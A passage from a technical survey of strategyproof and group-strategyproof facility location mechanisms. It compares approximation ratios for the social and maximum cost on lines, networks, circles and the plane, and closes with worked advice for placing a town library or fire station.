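The Proportional mechanism of Lu, Sun and colleagues places two facilities in any metric space. It picks one agent uniformly at random, picks a second with probability proportional to its distance from the first, and builds a facility at each agent's reported location. It is SP and has an approximation ratio of 4, so randomized mechanisms can avoid the linear ratio of deterministic ones. The result on groups at one location applies to it, but on some networks agents at different locations can all gain by misreporting together.

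Suppose four roads meet at a junction. Three agents are 1 unit from the junction on different roads, and a fourth is 7 units from it on the last road. Each near agent is 2 from the other two and 8 from the far one. The mechanism places a facility at any given near agent with probability 5/12. Otherwise that agent's nearest facility is 2 away, so its expected cost is 7/12 × 2 = 7/6. If the three near agents all report the junction, one facility goes there and the other goes to the far agent. Each near agent's cost then falls to 1, so the mechanism isn't weakly group strategyproof on trees.

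The Proportional mechanism isn't weakly group strategyproof (GSP) in the plane. Suppose there are two facilities, with three agents at the corners of a triangle and a fourth very far away. The far agent almost always gets one facility, and the mechanism places the other almost as random dictator would among the three near agents. Those three can therefore all gain by reporting the triangle's centre, as they can when there is only one facility. This example doesn't work on a line, where random dictator is weakly GSP, so it doesn't settle whether the Proportional mechanism is weakly GSP there.

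In August 2026, Ma and Peng (2026) reduced the best known ratio from 4 to 11/3 in *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*. Their Global Pair mechanism picks a pair of agents with probability proportional to the distance between them. It also has a ratio of 4, but its worst profiles differ from those of the Proportional mechanism. Running Proportional with probability 2/3 and Global Pair with probability 1/3 gives the ratio of 11/3.

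Ma and Peng prove that the mixture is SP in Euclidean spaces and on trees, though not in every metric space. It isn't weakly GSP on trees. In the junction example, Global Pair gives each of the three near agents an expected cost of 6/5, which falls to 1 if they all report the junction. The same lie therefore helps all three under both parts of the mixture.

*Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location* (Jia, 2026) extends Global Pair to k facilities on a line. The Product-Gap mechanism picks k reports with probability proportional to the product of the gaps between neighbouring chosen reports. For example, the reports 0, 1 and 3 have weight 1 × 2 = 2. For two facilities, the mechanism is the same as Global Pair, and a different mixture of it with Proportional lowers the ratio on a line to about 3.519.

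Jia proves that Product-Gap has a ratio of 2k for the social cost and is SP in expectation for two and three facilities. Its ratio of 6 for three facilities is the first that doesn't grow with the number of agents. The incentive results cover only lies by single agents, so they establish SP but neither form of GSP.

With four or more facilities, Product-Gap isn't even SP. Jia's counterexample for four facilities has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ agents, and the agent that lies reduces its expected cost by only about 0.0003%. A computer search over small groups could easily miss such a failure. The failure may have little practical importance, but the mechanism still meets none of the three requirements.

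### Allowing small gains

If small gains from lying are acceptable, a designer can replace SP with a weaker requirement. Fullerton and colleagues require only that an agent's cost when truthful be at most α times its cost after any lie, for some constant α, where α = 1 gives SP.

On a line, this relaxation alone doesn't help, because the ratio of a deterministic mechanism for two facilities must still grow in proportion to n. Fullerton and colleagues therefore also let the facilities leave the line, while the agents stay on it. They start with the two best sites and move each facility off the line by C/m, where C is the lowest possible social cost and m is the number of agents the facility serves. Each agent must travel this extra distance, which adds at most C per facility, so the total social cost is at most 3C.

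The detours make lying to get a closer facility much less attractive. With agents at −100, 0, 0 and 101, C is 100, and the facility at 0 serves three agents. The agent at −100 travels 100 along the line and 33.3 off it, or 133.3 in total. If it reports −102, C becomes 101, and a facility at −102 serves this agent alone. The agent travels 2 along the line and 101 off it, or 103 in total. The lie reduces its total distance by a factor of about 1.3, compared with 50 when the facilities stay on the line.

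The lie still lowers the agent's cost, so the mechanism fails SP and both forms of GSP. Limiting each agent's gain also protects less against groups than SP does. Under SP, agents at the same location can't gain by lying together, because if they switch back to the truth one at a time, no switch raises their cost. Under the relaxed requirement, each switch may multiply their cost by up to α, so the same argument only limits the joint gain of m agents at one location to a factor of α^m.

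## What each requirement costs, and which one to ask for

A stronger requirement leaves fewer mechanisms to choose from, so the best possible ratio can only stay the same or get worse. The table shows how much worse it gets for one facility and at least three agents. An A after a ratio means some mechanism achieves it, and an L means no mechanism can do better, so a ratio with both letters is the best possible. An A also holds in the columns to its left, and an L in the columns to its right. L* covers only translation-invariant mechanisms, meaning that if all reports shift by some amount, the facility shifts by the same amount.

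| Space | Objective | Lotteries | SP | Weak GSP | Strong GSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line or tree | Social | Yes or no | 1 (A, L) | 1 (A, L) | 1 (A, L) |
| Network with a cycle | Social | No | n − 1 (A, L) | n − 1 (A, L) | n − 1 (A, L) |
| Plane | Social | No | √2 (A, L) | n − 1 (A, L) | n − 1 (A, L) |
| Three or more dimensions | Social | No | 1.55 (A) | n − 1 (A, L) | n − 1 (A, L) |
| All of these | Maximum | No | 2 (A, L) | 2 (A, L) | 2 (A, L) |
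| Circle | Social | Yes | 7/4 for odd n (A); 1.045 for n = 3 (L) | 2 − 2/n (A) | n − 1 (A) |
| General network | Social | Yes | 2 − 2/n (A) | n − 1 (A); about n^(1−ε) (L) | n − 1 (A); about n^(1−ε) (L) |
| Plane | Social | Yes | 4/π (A) | n/2 (A); n/2 − 1 (L*) | n − 1 (A); n/2 − 1 (L*) |
| Line | Maximum | Yes | 3/2 (A, L) | 3/2 (A, L) | 2 (A, L) |
| Circle | Maximum | Yes | 3/2 (A, L) | 2 (A) | 2 (A) |
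| Tree | Maximum | Yes | 2 − 2/(n + 2) (A); near 2 for large n (L) | 2 (A) | 2 (A, L) |
| Plane | Maximum | Yes | 2 − 1.58/(n + 2) (A); 1.605 for large n (L) | 2 (A, L*) | 2 (A, L*) |

Requiring protection against coalitions has little effect on the achievable ratio for the maximum cost. A dictatorship is strongly GSP and has a ratio of 2 in every space, because any agent's distance to the dictator is at most the agent's distance to the best site plus the dictator's. For the social cost, the same requirement can raise the ratio from a small constant to roughly the number of agents.

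### What SP alone allows

In the plane, the coordinate-wise median has a social-cost ratio of √2, which Ma and Peng list as the lowest ratio a deterministic SP mechanism can achieve. The median of each coordinate minimizes the sum of differences in that coordinate, so the rule minimizes the total city-block distance. City-block distance is never shorter than straight-line distance and at most √2 times as long. The rule's social cost is therefore at most √2 times the lowest possible.

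Suppose 50 agents are at (1, 0), 50 are at (0, 1) and one is at (1, 1). The rule picks (1, 1), for a social cost of 100, while (0.5, 0.5) would give 71.4. The ratio is 1.40, and it approaches √2 as the two large groups grow.

The same proof gives a bound of √d in d dimensions, which was the best known until Gravin and Jia (2025) showed in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝ^d* that the ratio is below 1.55 in every dimension.

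In the plane, a lottery improves on the ratio of √2 by rotating the coordinate axes by a random angle and then taking the coordinate-wise median. The mechanism is SP in every realization because the coordinate-wise median is SP for any fixed axes. A segment of length 1 at an angle θ to the axes has city-block length |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 4/π, or about 1.27, over all angles. Replacing √2 with this average in the proof gives a ratio of 4/π. Hastings and Ivkov credit the mechanism to Barak (2026) and add that nobody has found a general lower bound for lotteries under this objective.

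*The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (Song, 2026) extends the analysis to objectives between the social cost and the maximum cost. Each objective is the p-th root of the sum of the agents' costs, each raised to the power p. Setting p = 1 gives the social cost, and a very large p comes close to the maximum cost. The rotated median's approximation ratio rises from 4/π towards √2 as p goes from 1 to 2.

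On a circle, lotteries help even more, because every deterministic, onto, SP mechanism there is a dictatorship. *Strategyproof Facility Location for Five Agents on a Circle using PCD* (Farjoun, 2025) studies a lottery that picks each report with probability proportional to the length of the arc facing it. In the earlier daily-meeting example, with ideal times of 0:00, 3:00 and 14:00, the facing arcs are 11, 10 and 3 hours long. The lottery's expected total distance is 14.4 hours, compared with 16 under random dictator.

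This lottery is SP for any odd number of agents. Farjoun proves that its ratio for five agents is 7 − 4√2, or about 1.34, compared with 1.6 for random dictator. Farjoun also reports that Rogowski and Dziubiński mixed the two lotteries in 2025 and got a ratio of at most 7/4 for every odd n. For odd n, this disproves a conjecture of Alon and colleagues that no SP mechanism on a circle has a ratio below 2 by a fixed margin. These results cover only lies by single agents, so random dictator still has the best known ratio under weak GSP.

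An example with two agents in the plane shows how much weak GSP increases the maximum cost. Nguyễn and colleagues treat the two reports as opposite corners of a square and place the facility at one of the other two corners, each with probability 1/2. If the agents are 1 apart, each is always 1/√2 (about 0.71) from the facility. The lowest possible maximum cost is 1/2, so the ratio is √2, which is better than the 3/2 achievable on a line.

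To see why the mechanism is SP, suppose agent 2 lies, which changes the square. A quarter turn around agent 1's report takes one possible site to the other and moves agent 2's true location to a point √2 away. The turn preserves distances, so agent 2's distances to the two sites add up to the length of a path from its true location to that point, which is at least √2. Its expected cost is therefore at least 1/√2, which is its expected cost when it tells the truth.

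The mechanism isn't weakly GSP. If both agents report the midpoint, the facility goes there and both costs fall from 0.71 to 0.5. A unanimous, weakly GSP mechanism must keep the facility on the segment between the two agents, so the 3/2 limit for the line applies again.

Larger groups make the problem harder even under SP. *Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms* starts with three equal groups at the corners of a triangle, each 1 away from its centre. The total distance from any site to the corners is at least 3, so the facility's expected distance from at least one corner is at least 1. The group at that corner then spreads out over a circle of radius √3 centred there, which passes through the other two corners. Under SP, agents at one location can't gain by lying together, so the facility's expected distance from the old corner is still at least 1.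 Some agent on the far side of the circle is about √3 farther from the facility than the old corner is, so the expected maximum distance is at least about 1 + √3. A facility at the old corner would be within √3 of everyone, so the ratio is at least 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.577.

Nguyễn and colleagues raise this bound to 1.605. Hastings and Ivkov split one group after another in new directions and show that the bound approaches 2 as both the number of dimensions and the number of agents grow.

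### Why coalitions are costly on general networks

Random dictator has a ratio of at most 2 − 2/n for the social cost in any metric space. The direct distance between two agents is never longer than the distance through the best site. If every trip went through that site, the average total distance to a randomly chosen agent would be exactly 2 − 2/n times the lowest social cost.

Nguyễn and colleagues describe 2 as the exact limit for SP in general metric spaces. However, Nguyen's proof of the lower bound allows the facility at only two sites, and random dictator can't place it at an agent's home unless that home is one of them. Under this restriction, even two agents on a line force a ratio near 2. Suppose the sites are 0 and 2, and the agents are just to the left and right of 1. One site, say 0, is chosen with probability at most 1/2. If the left agent reports 0 instead, SP requires that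 this probability not rise, because otherwise the agent would gain by lying. When that agent really is at 0, a facility at 0 has a social cost of about 1 and a facility at 2 has one of about 3, so the expected cost is at least about 2.

The ratio is far worse under weak GSP. Nguyen proves, as Alon and colleagues had conjectured, that for any small ε > 0 there are networks on which every weakly GSP mechanism, with or without lotteries, has a ratio of at least about n^(1−ε). A dictatorship has a ratio of n − 1, so lotteries can barely improve on it.

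Nguyen introduces the idea with a deterministic mechanism. Agents 1 to n live at homes that are all at distance 1 from each other. For each agent i, there is a meeting point v_i at distance 2 − ε from agent i's home and 1 − ε from every other home.

Suppose the mechanism places the facility at agent 1's home. All the others are 1 away and would prefer v_1, so under weak GSP the facility can't go to v_1 when they all report it. But if those n − 1 reports are true, the mechanism leaves each of these agents at least 1 − ε from the facility, while with a facility at v_1 only agent 1 would have to travel. The ratio is about (n − 1)/2.

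If the mechanism places the facility at v_1 instead, Nguyen has agents 1 to n − 1 report v_n. This lowers agent 1's cost from 2 − ε to 1 − ε but leaves the others' costs at 1 − ε, so the step works only against strong GSP.

The main construction avoids such ties by making the distances slightly unequal. This small version has three groups of agents and three meeting points.

| Meeting point | Distance from group 1 | Distance from group 2 | Distance from group 3 |
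|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| B | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| C | 1.01 | 1.25 | 1.05 |

Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to A, groups 1 and 3 prefer C to B, and groups 2 and 3 prefer A to C. Whichever point the mechanism chooses, two of the three groups prefer the same other point. A lottery that gives each point probability 1/3 has the same problem. Everyone's expected distance is about 1.10, and for each point, two groups would gain if the mechanism chose it for certain.

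Weak GSP therefore prevents the mechanism from choosing a point with certainty when everyone in two of the groups reports it. The mechanism must choose other sites with some probability δ. If those agents really are at that point, each has an expected cost of at least about δ, although a facility there would inconvenience only the third group.

With m groups, only one is left out of the coalition. Nguyen also builds each group as a smaller copy of the whole network, so most agents in the remaining group can misreport too. After this construction is repeated enough times, very few agents remain outside the coalition. The lowest possible social cost is then very small compared with n, while δ shrinks only slowly as n grows.

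### Why coalitions are costly in the plane

The theorems of Tang and colleagues cover every strictly convex space of two or more dimensions. In such a space, a detour off the straight line is always longer. Straight-line distance has this property, but city-block distance doesn't, because many routes along a grid are equally short.

The proof that every deterministic, unanimous, weakly GSP mechanism is a dictatorship starts with two agents.

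1. The facility is always on the segment between the two reports. Otherwise, some point on the segment would be closer to both agents, and both could report it.
2. Suppose the facility is at agent 1's location while agent 2 is elsewhere. Let agent 2 move by less than its distance to agent 1. The new facility is on the segment from agent 1 to agent 2's new location. Every point there except agent 1's location is closer to agent 2's old location than agent 1 is, so by SP the facility stays at agent 1. In a series of such moves, agent 2 can go anywhere. Tang and colleagues use a similar argument to move agent 1, which makes agent 1 a dictator.
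3. Suppose the facility is at a point y strictly between the agents. If agent 1 moves to y, the facility stays there, so it is now at agent 1's location. By step 2, agent 1 is a dictator, but then the facility would have been at agent 1's location from the start.

On a line, step 2 fails because agent 2 can't reach the other side of agent 1 without passing through it. This is why a rule such as picking the leftmost report can exist on a line but not in the plane. For more agents, Tang and colleagues tie the agents into two groups, apply the two-agent result, and then use induction.

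A weakly GSP mechanism that uses lotteries may have two dictators. Tang and colleagues call a mechanism 2-dictatorial if it only ever chooses sites on the segment between the reports of two fixed agents. They prove that every unanimous, translation-invariant, weakly GSP mechanism is 2-dictatorial.

Tang and colleagues' proof uses the fact that under SP, when an agent moves a distance s, its expected cost changes by at most s. Otherwise, it would gain by lying at one of the two locations. Weak GSP restricts a lottery to a segment between two agents, so with three agents at the corners of a triangle, any lottery lies along one side. The proof stretches the triangle in small steps until the third agent is far from that side. The lottery can't jump to another side during a step, because some agent's cost would change too much. From this, they deduce that two of the agents can place the facility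 anywhere by reporting the same point. These two could then both gain whenever the lottery left the segment between them.

Translation invariance rules out mechanisms whose choice of second dictator depends on a fixed location. For example, Tang and colleagues describe a weakly GSP mechanism that picks agent 1's report with probability 2/3. Otherwise, it picks a point in the direction of agent 2 or agent 3, depending on which side of a fixed line agent 1 is on. Chan and colleagues apply the resulting bound of 2 for the maximum cost to all randomized weakly GSP mechanisms, but the theorem behind it doesn't cover mechanisms like this one.

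The bounds follow from one example. Suppose the two dictators are at 1 and the other n − 2 agents are at 0. The mechanism puts the facility at 1, for a social cost of n − 2, while a facility at 0 would have a social cost of 2, so the ratio is n/2 − 1. The maximum cost is 1, while a facility at 1/2 would have a maximum cost of 1/2, so the ratio for maximum cost is 2.

Tang and colleagues nearly match the first bound by applying LRM's probabilities to the reports of two fixed agents and their midpoint. If one of these agents is at 1 and everyone else is at 0, the expected social cost is n/2, while the lowest possible is 1. For three or more agents on a map, no unanimous, translation-invariant, weakly GSP mechanism is anonymous, so a town that wants the first two properties has to choose between treating all residents alike and having full protection against coalitions.

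### When strong GSP costs much more than weak GSP

In the table, requiring strong rather than weak GSP often worsens the guarantee only slightly or not at all. Chan, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for Extending the Accessibility of Facilities*, describe a problem where it makes the guarantee much worse. The facility is fixed at 0 on a street, and the town can run a free shuttle along a stretch of length at most d. Each agent's cost is the part of its distance to the facility that the shuttle doesn't cover. If the shuttle runs from −1 to 1, agents at −2, 0.8 and 3 have costs of 1, 0 and 2.

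A weakly GSP mechanism achieves the lowest possible social cost here. It keeps the facility on the shuttle's route and positions the route so that about as many agents are at or beyond its left end as its right end. As with the median, exaggerating doesn't change how many agents are on each side.

The mechanism isn't strongly GSP. Suppose d is 1 and six agents are at −1, −0.1, −0.1, 1, 1 and 1. The shuttle runs from −0.1 to 0.9. If the two agents at −0.1 both report −1, it runs from −1 to 0 instead. Their costs stay at 0, and the cost of the agent at −1 falls from 0.9 to 0. The cost of each agent at 1 rises from 0.1 to 1.

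Any strongly GSP mechanism has a ratio of at least (n + 2)/4 for the social cost. To see why, let d = 1 and let n be even. Suppose the shuttle covers a length a of the street between −1 and 0, and a length b between 0 and 1, so a + b is at most 1.

1. Compare a profile with half the agents at −1 and half at 1 with a second profile, where all but one of the agents at −1 are at 0 instead. If a were larger at the second profile, the agents at −1 in the first could all gain by having all but one of them report 0. If a were larger at the first, the agents at 0 in the second could report −1 and help the agent there at no cost to themselves. So a is the same at both.
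2. The length b is also the same at both. Otherwise, all agents together could switch to the profile with the larger b, which would help the agents at 1 and hurt nobody.
3. By symmetry, a and b are also the same at the mirror image of the second profile, with one agent at 1 and half the agents at −1.
4. At least one of a and b is at most 1/2. If it is b, the n/2 agents at 1 in the second profile each have a cost of at least 1/2, and the social cost is at least n/4 + 1/2. A shuttle from 0 to 1 would have reduced it to 1. If it is a, the same happens at the mirror image.

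This argument doesn't apply to weak GSP, because the agents at 0 gain nothing from their lie. With 100 agents, a weakly GSP mechanism can have a ratio of 1, but every strongly GSP mechanism has a ratio of at least 25.5. Using lotteries doesn't lower this bound, since the same argument works with expected lengths. The best known strongly GSP mechanism starts the shuttle at the leftmost report, or at the nearest point that keeps the facility on the route, and has a ratio of n − 1. For the maximum cost, this mechanism has a ratio of 2, which no deterministic SP mechanism can beat, so requiring strong GSP instead of SP doesn't raise the best deterministic ratio.

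### Choosing a requirement

If the aim is a low social cost and one facility can go anywhere on a line or a tree, the median achieves the minimum and meets all three requirements. In other settings, the choice of requirement depends on what the agents can do outside the mechanism.

SP is enough if agents can't coordinate. To manipulate an SP mechanism, agents must form a coalition with compatible interests, estimate what everyone else will report, and trust each other to tell the agreed lie. Five companies that meet every month may manage this, but thousands of strangers probably won't. Coordination is even harder when reports are secret.

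If agents can pay each other, neither form of GSP is enough to prevent collusion, although strong GSP makes deals more expensive. The town then needs a safeguard outside the mechanism, such as checking reported addresses against a register.

Strong GSP matters only if agents are likely to be indifferent between outcomes. With fixed plots, several facilities, lotteries or free shuttles, some agents can misreport to help others without making themselves worse off. Strong GSP may also lead to much worse outcomes in these settings, so a designer should insist on it only if agents are likely to help each other in this way.

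### A street

Suppose 101 households live along a 10 km street, with one at each end. To place a library, the town should use the median reported location, whether or not neighbours talk to each other.

For a fire station, the maximum cost matters, and the lowest possible is 5 km. LRM has a better worst-case ratio than the median, 3/2 compared with 2, but its expected maximum cost on this street is always 7.5 km. The median does better than that whenever it lies between the 2.5 km and 7.5 km marks. MinMaxP does better still, because the town knows where the street begins and ends and can use the midpoint as the prediction. The station then goes there, and the mechanism is strongly GSP.

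If only two plots are available, the town should ask for weak GSP and let the households vote. The social cost of the majority's plot is at most three times that of the other plot. This is because each household that voted for the winning plot lives at least half the distance between the plots away from the losing one, while each household that voted for the losing plot has at most that full distance added to its trip. Under strong GSP, the town could use only a constant rule or a veto rule. With 101 households, a veto rule can choose a plot whose social cost is 201 times that of the better plot.

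### A town map

Now suppose the 101 households are spread across a town and care about straight-line distance. The table gives the worst-case ratio for the social cost under five rules.

| Rule | Strongest requirement met | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median with randomly turned axes | SP | 1.27 |
| Coordinate-wise median | SP | 1.41 |
| Random dictator | SP | 1.98 |
| Lottery between two fixed households and their midpoint | Weak GSP | 50.5 |
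| Dictatorship | Strong GSP | 100 |

For a library, the town should ask only for SP and make coordination difficult. Turning the axes at random lowers the ratio but doesn't stop joint lies. Consider again the agents at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (10, 10). The first two are √2 apart, so their distances to the facility add up to at least √2 for any axes and more than that for some. By symmetry, their expected distances are equal, so each is more than √2/2, or about 0.71. If both report (0.5, 0.5), the facility goes there whatever the axes, and each is exactly √2/2 away.

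If the streets form a rectangular grid and residents walk along them, the coordinate-wise median minimizes the social cost and is also weakly GSP. The town should therefore find out how residents travel before it gives up on protection against coalitions.

A town where organized groups are a serious threat can also shortlist two plots and hold a majority vote. The vote is weakly GSP on any map, and the winning plot's social cost is again at most three times that of the better plot. This bound is only relative to the shortlist, so the town has to choose the two plots well, without using the households' reports.

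For a fire station, coalitions are a smaller concern. With 101 households, the best known SP lottery has a ratio of 1.985 for the maximum cost, and a dictatorship has a ratio of 2. If the town accepts that slightly higher ratio, it can get strong GSP by naming one household in advance as the dictator, preferably one near the centre according to public records.
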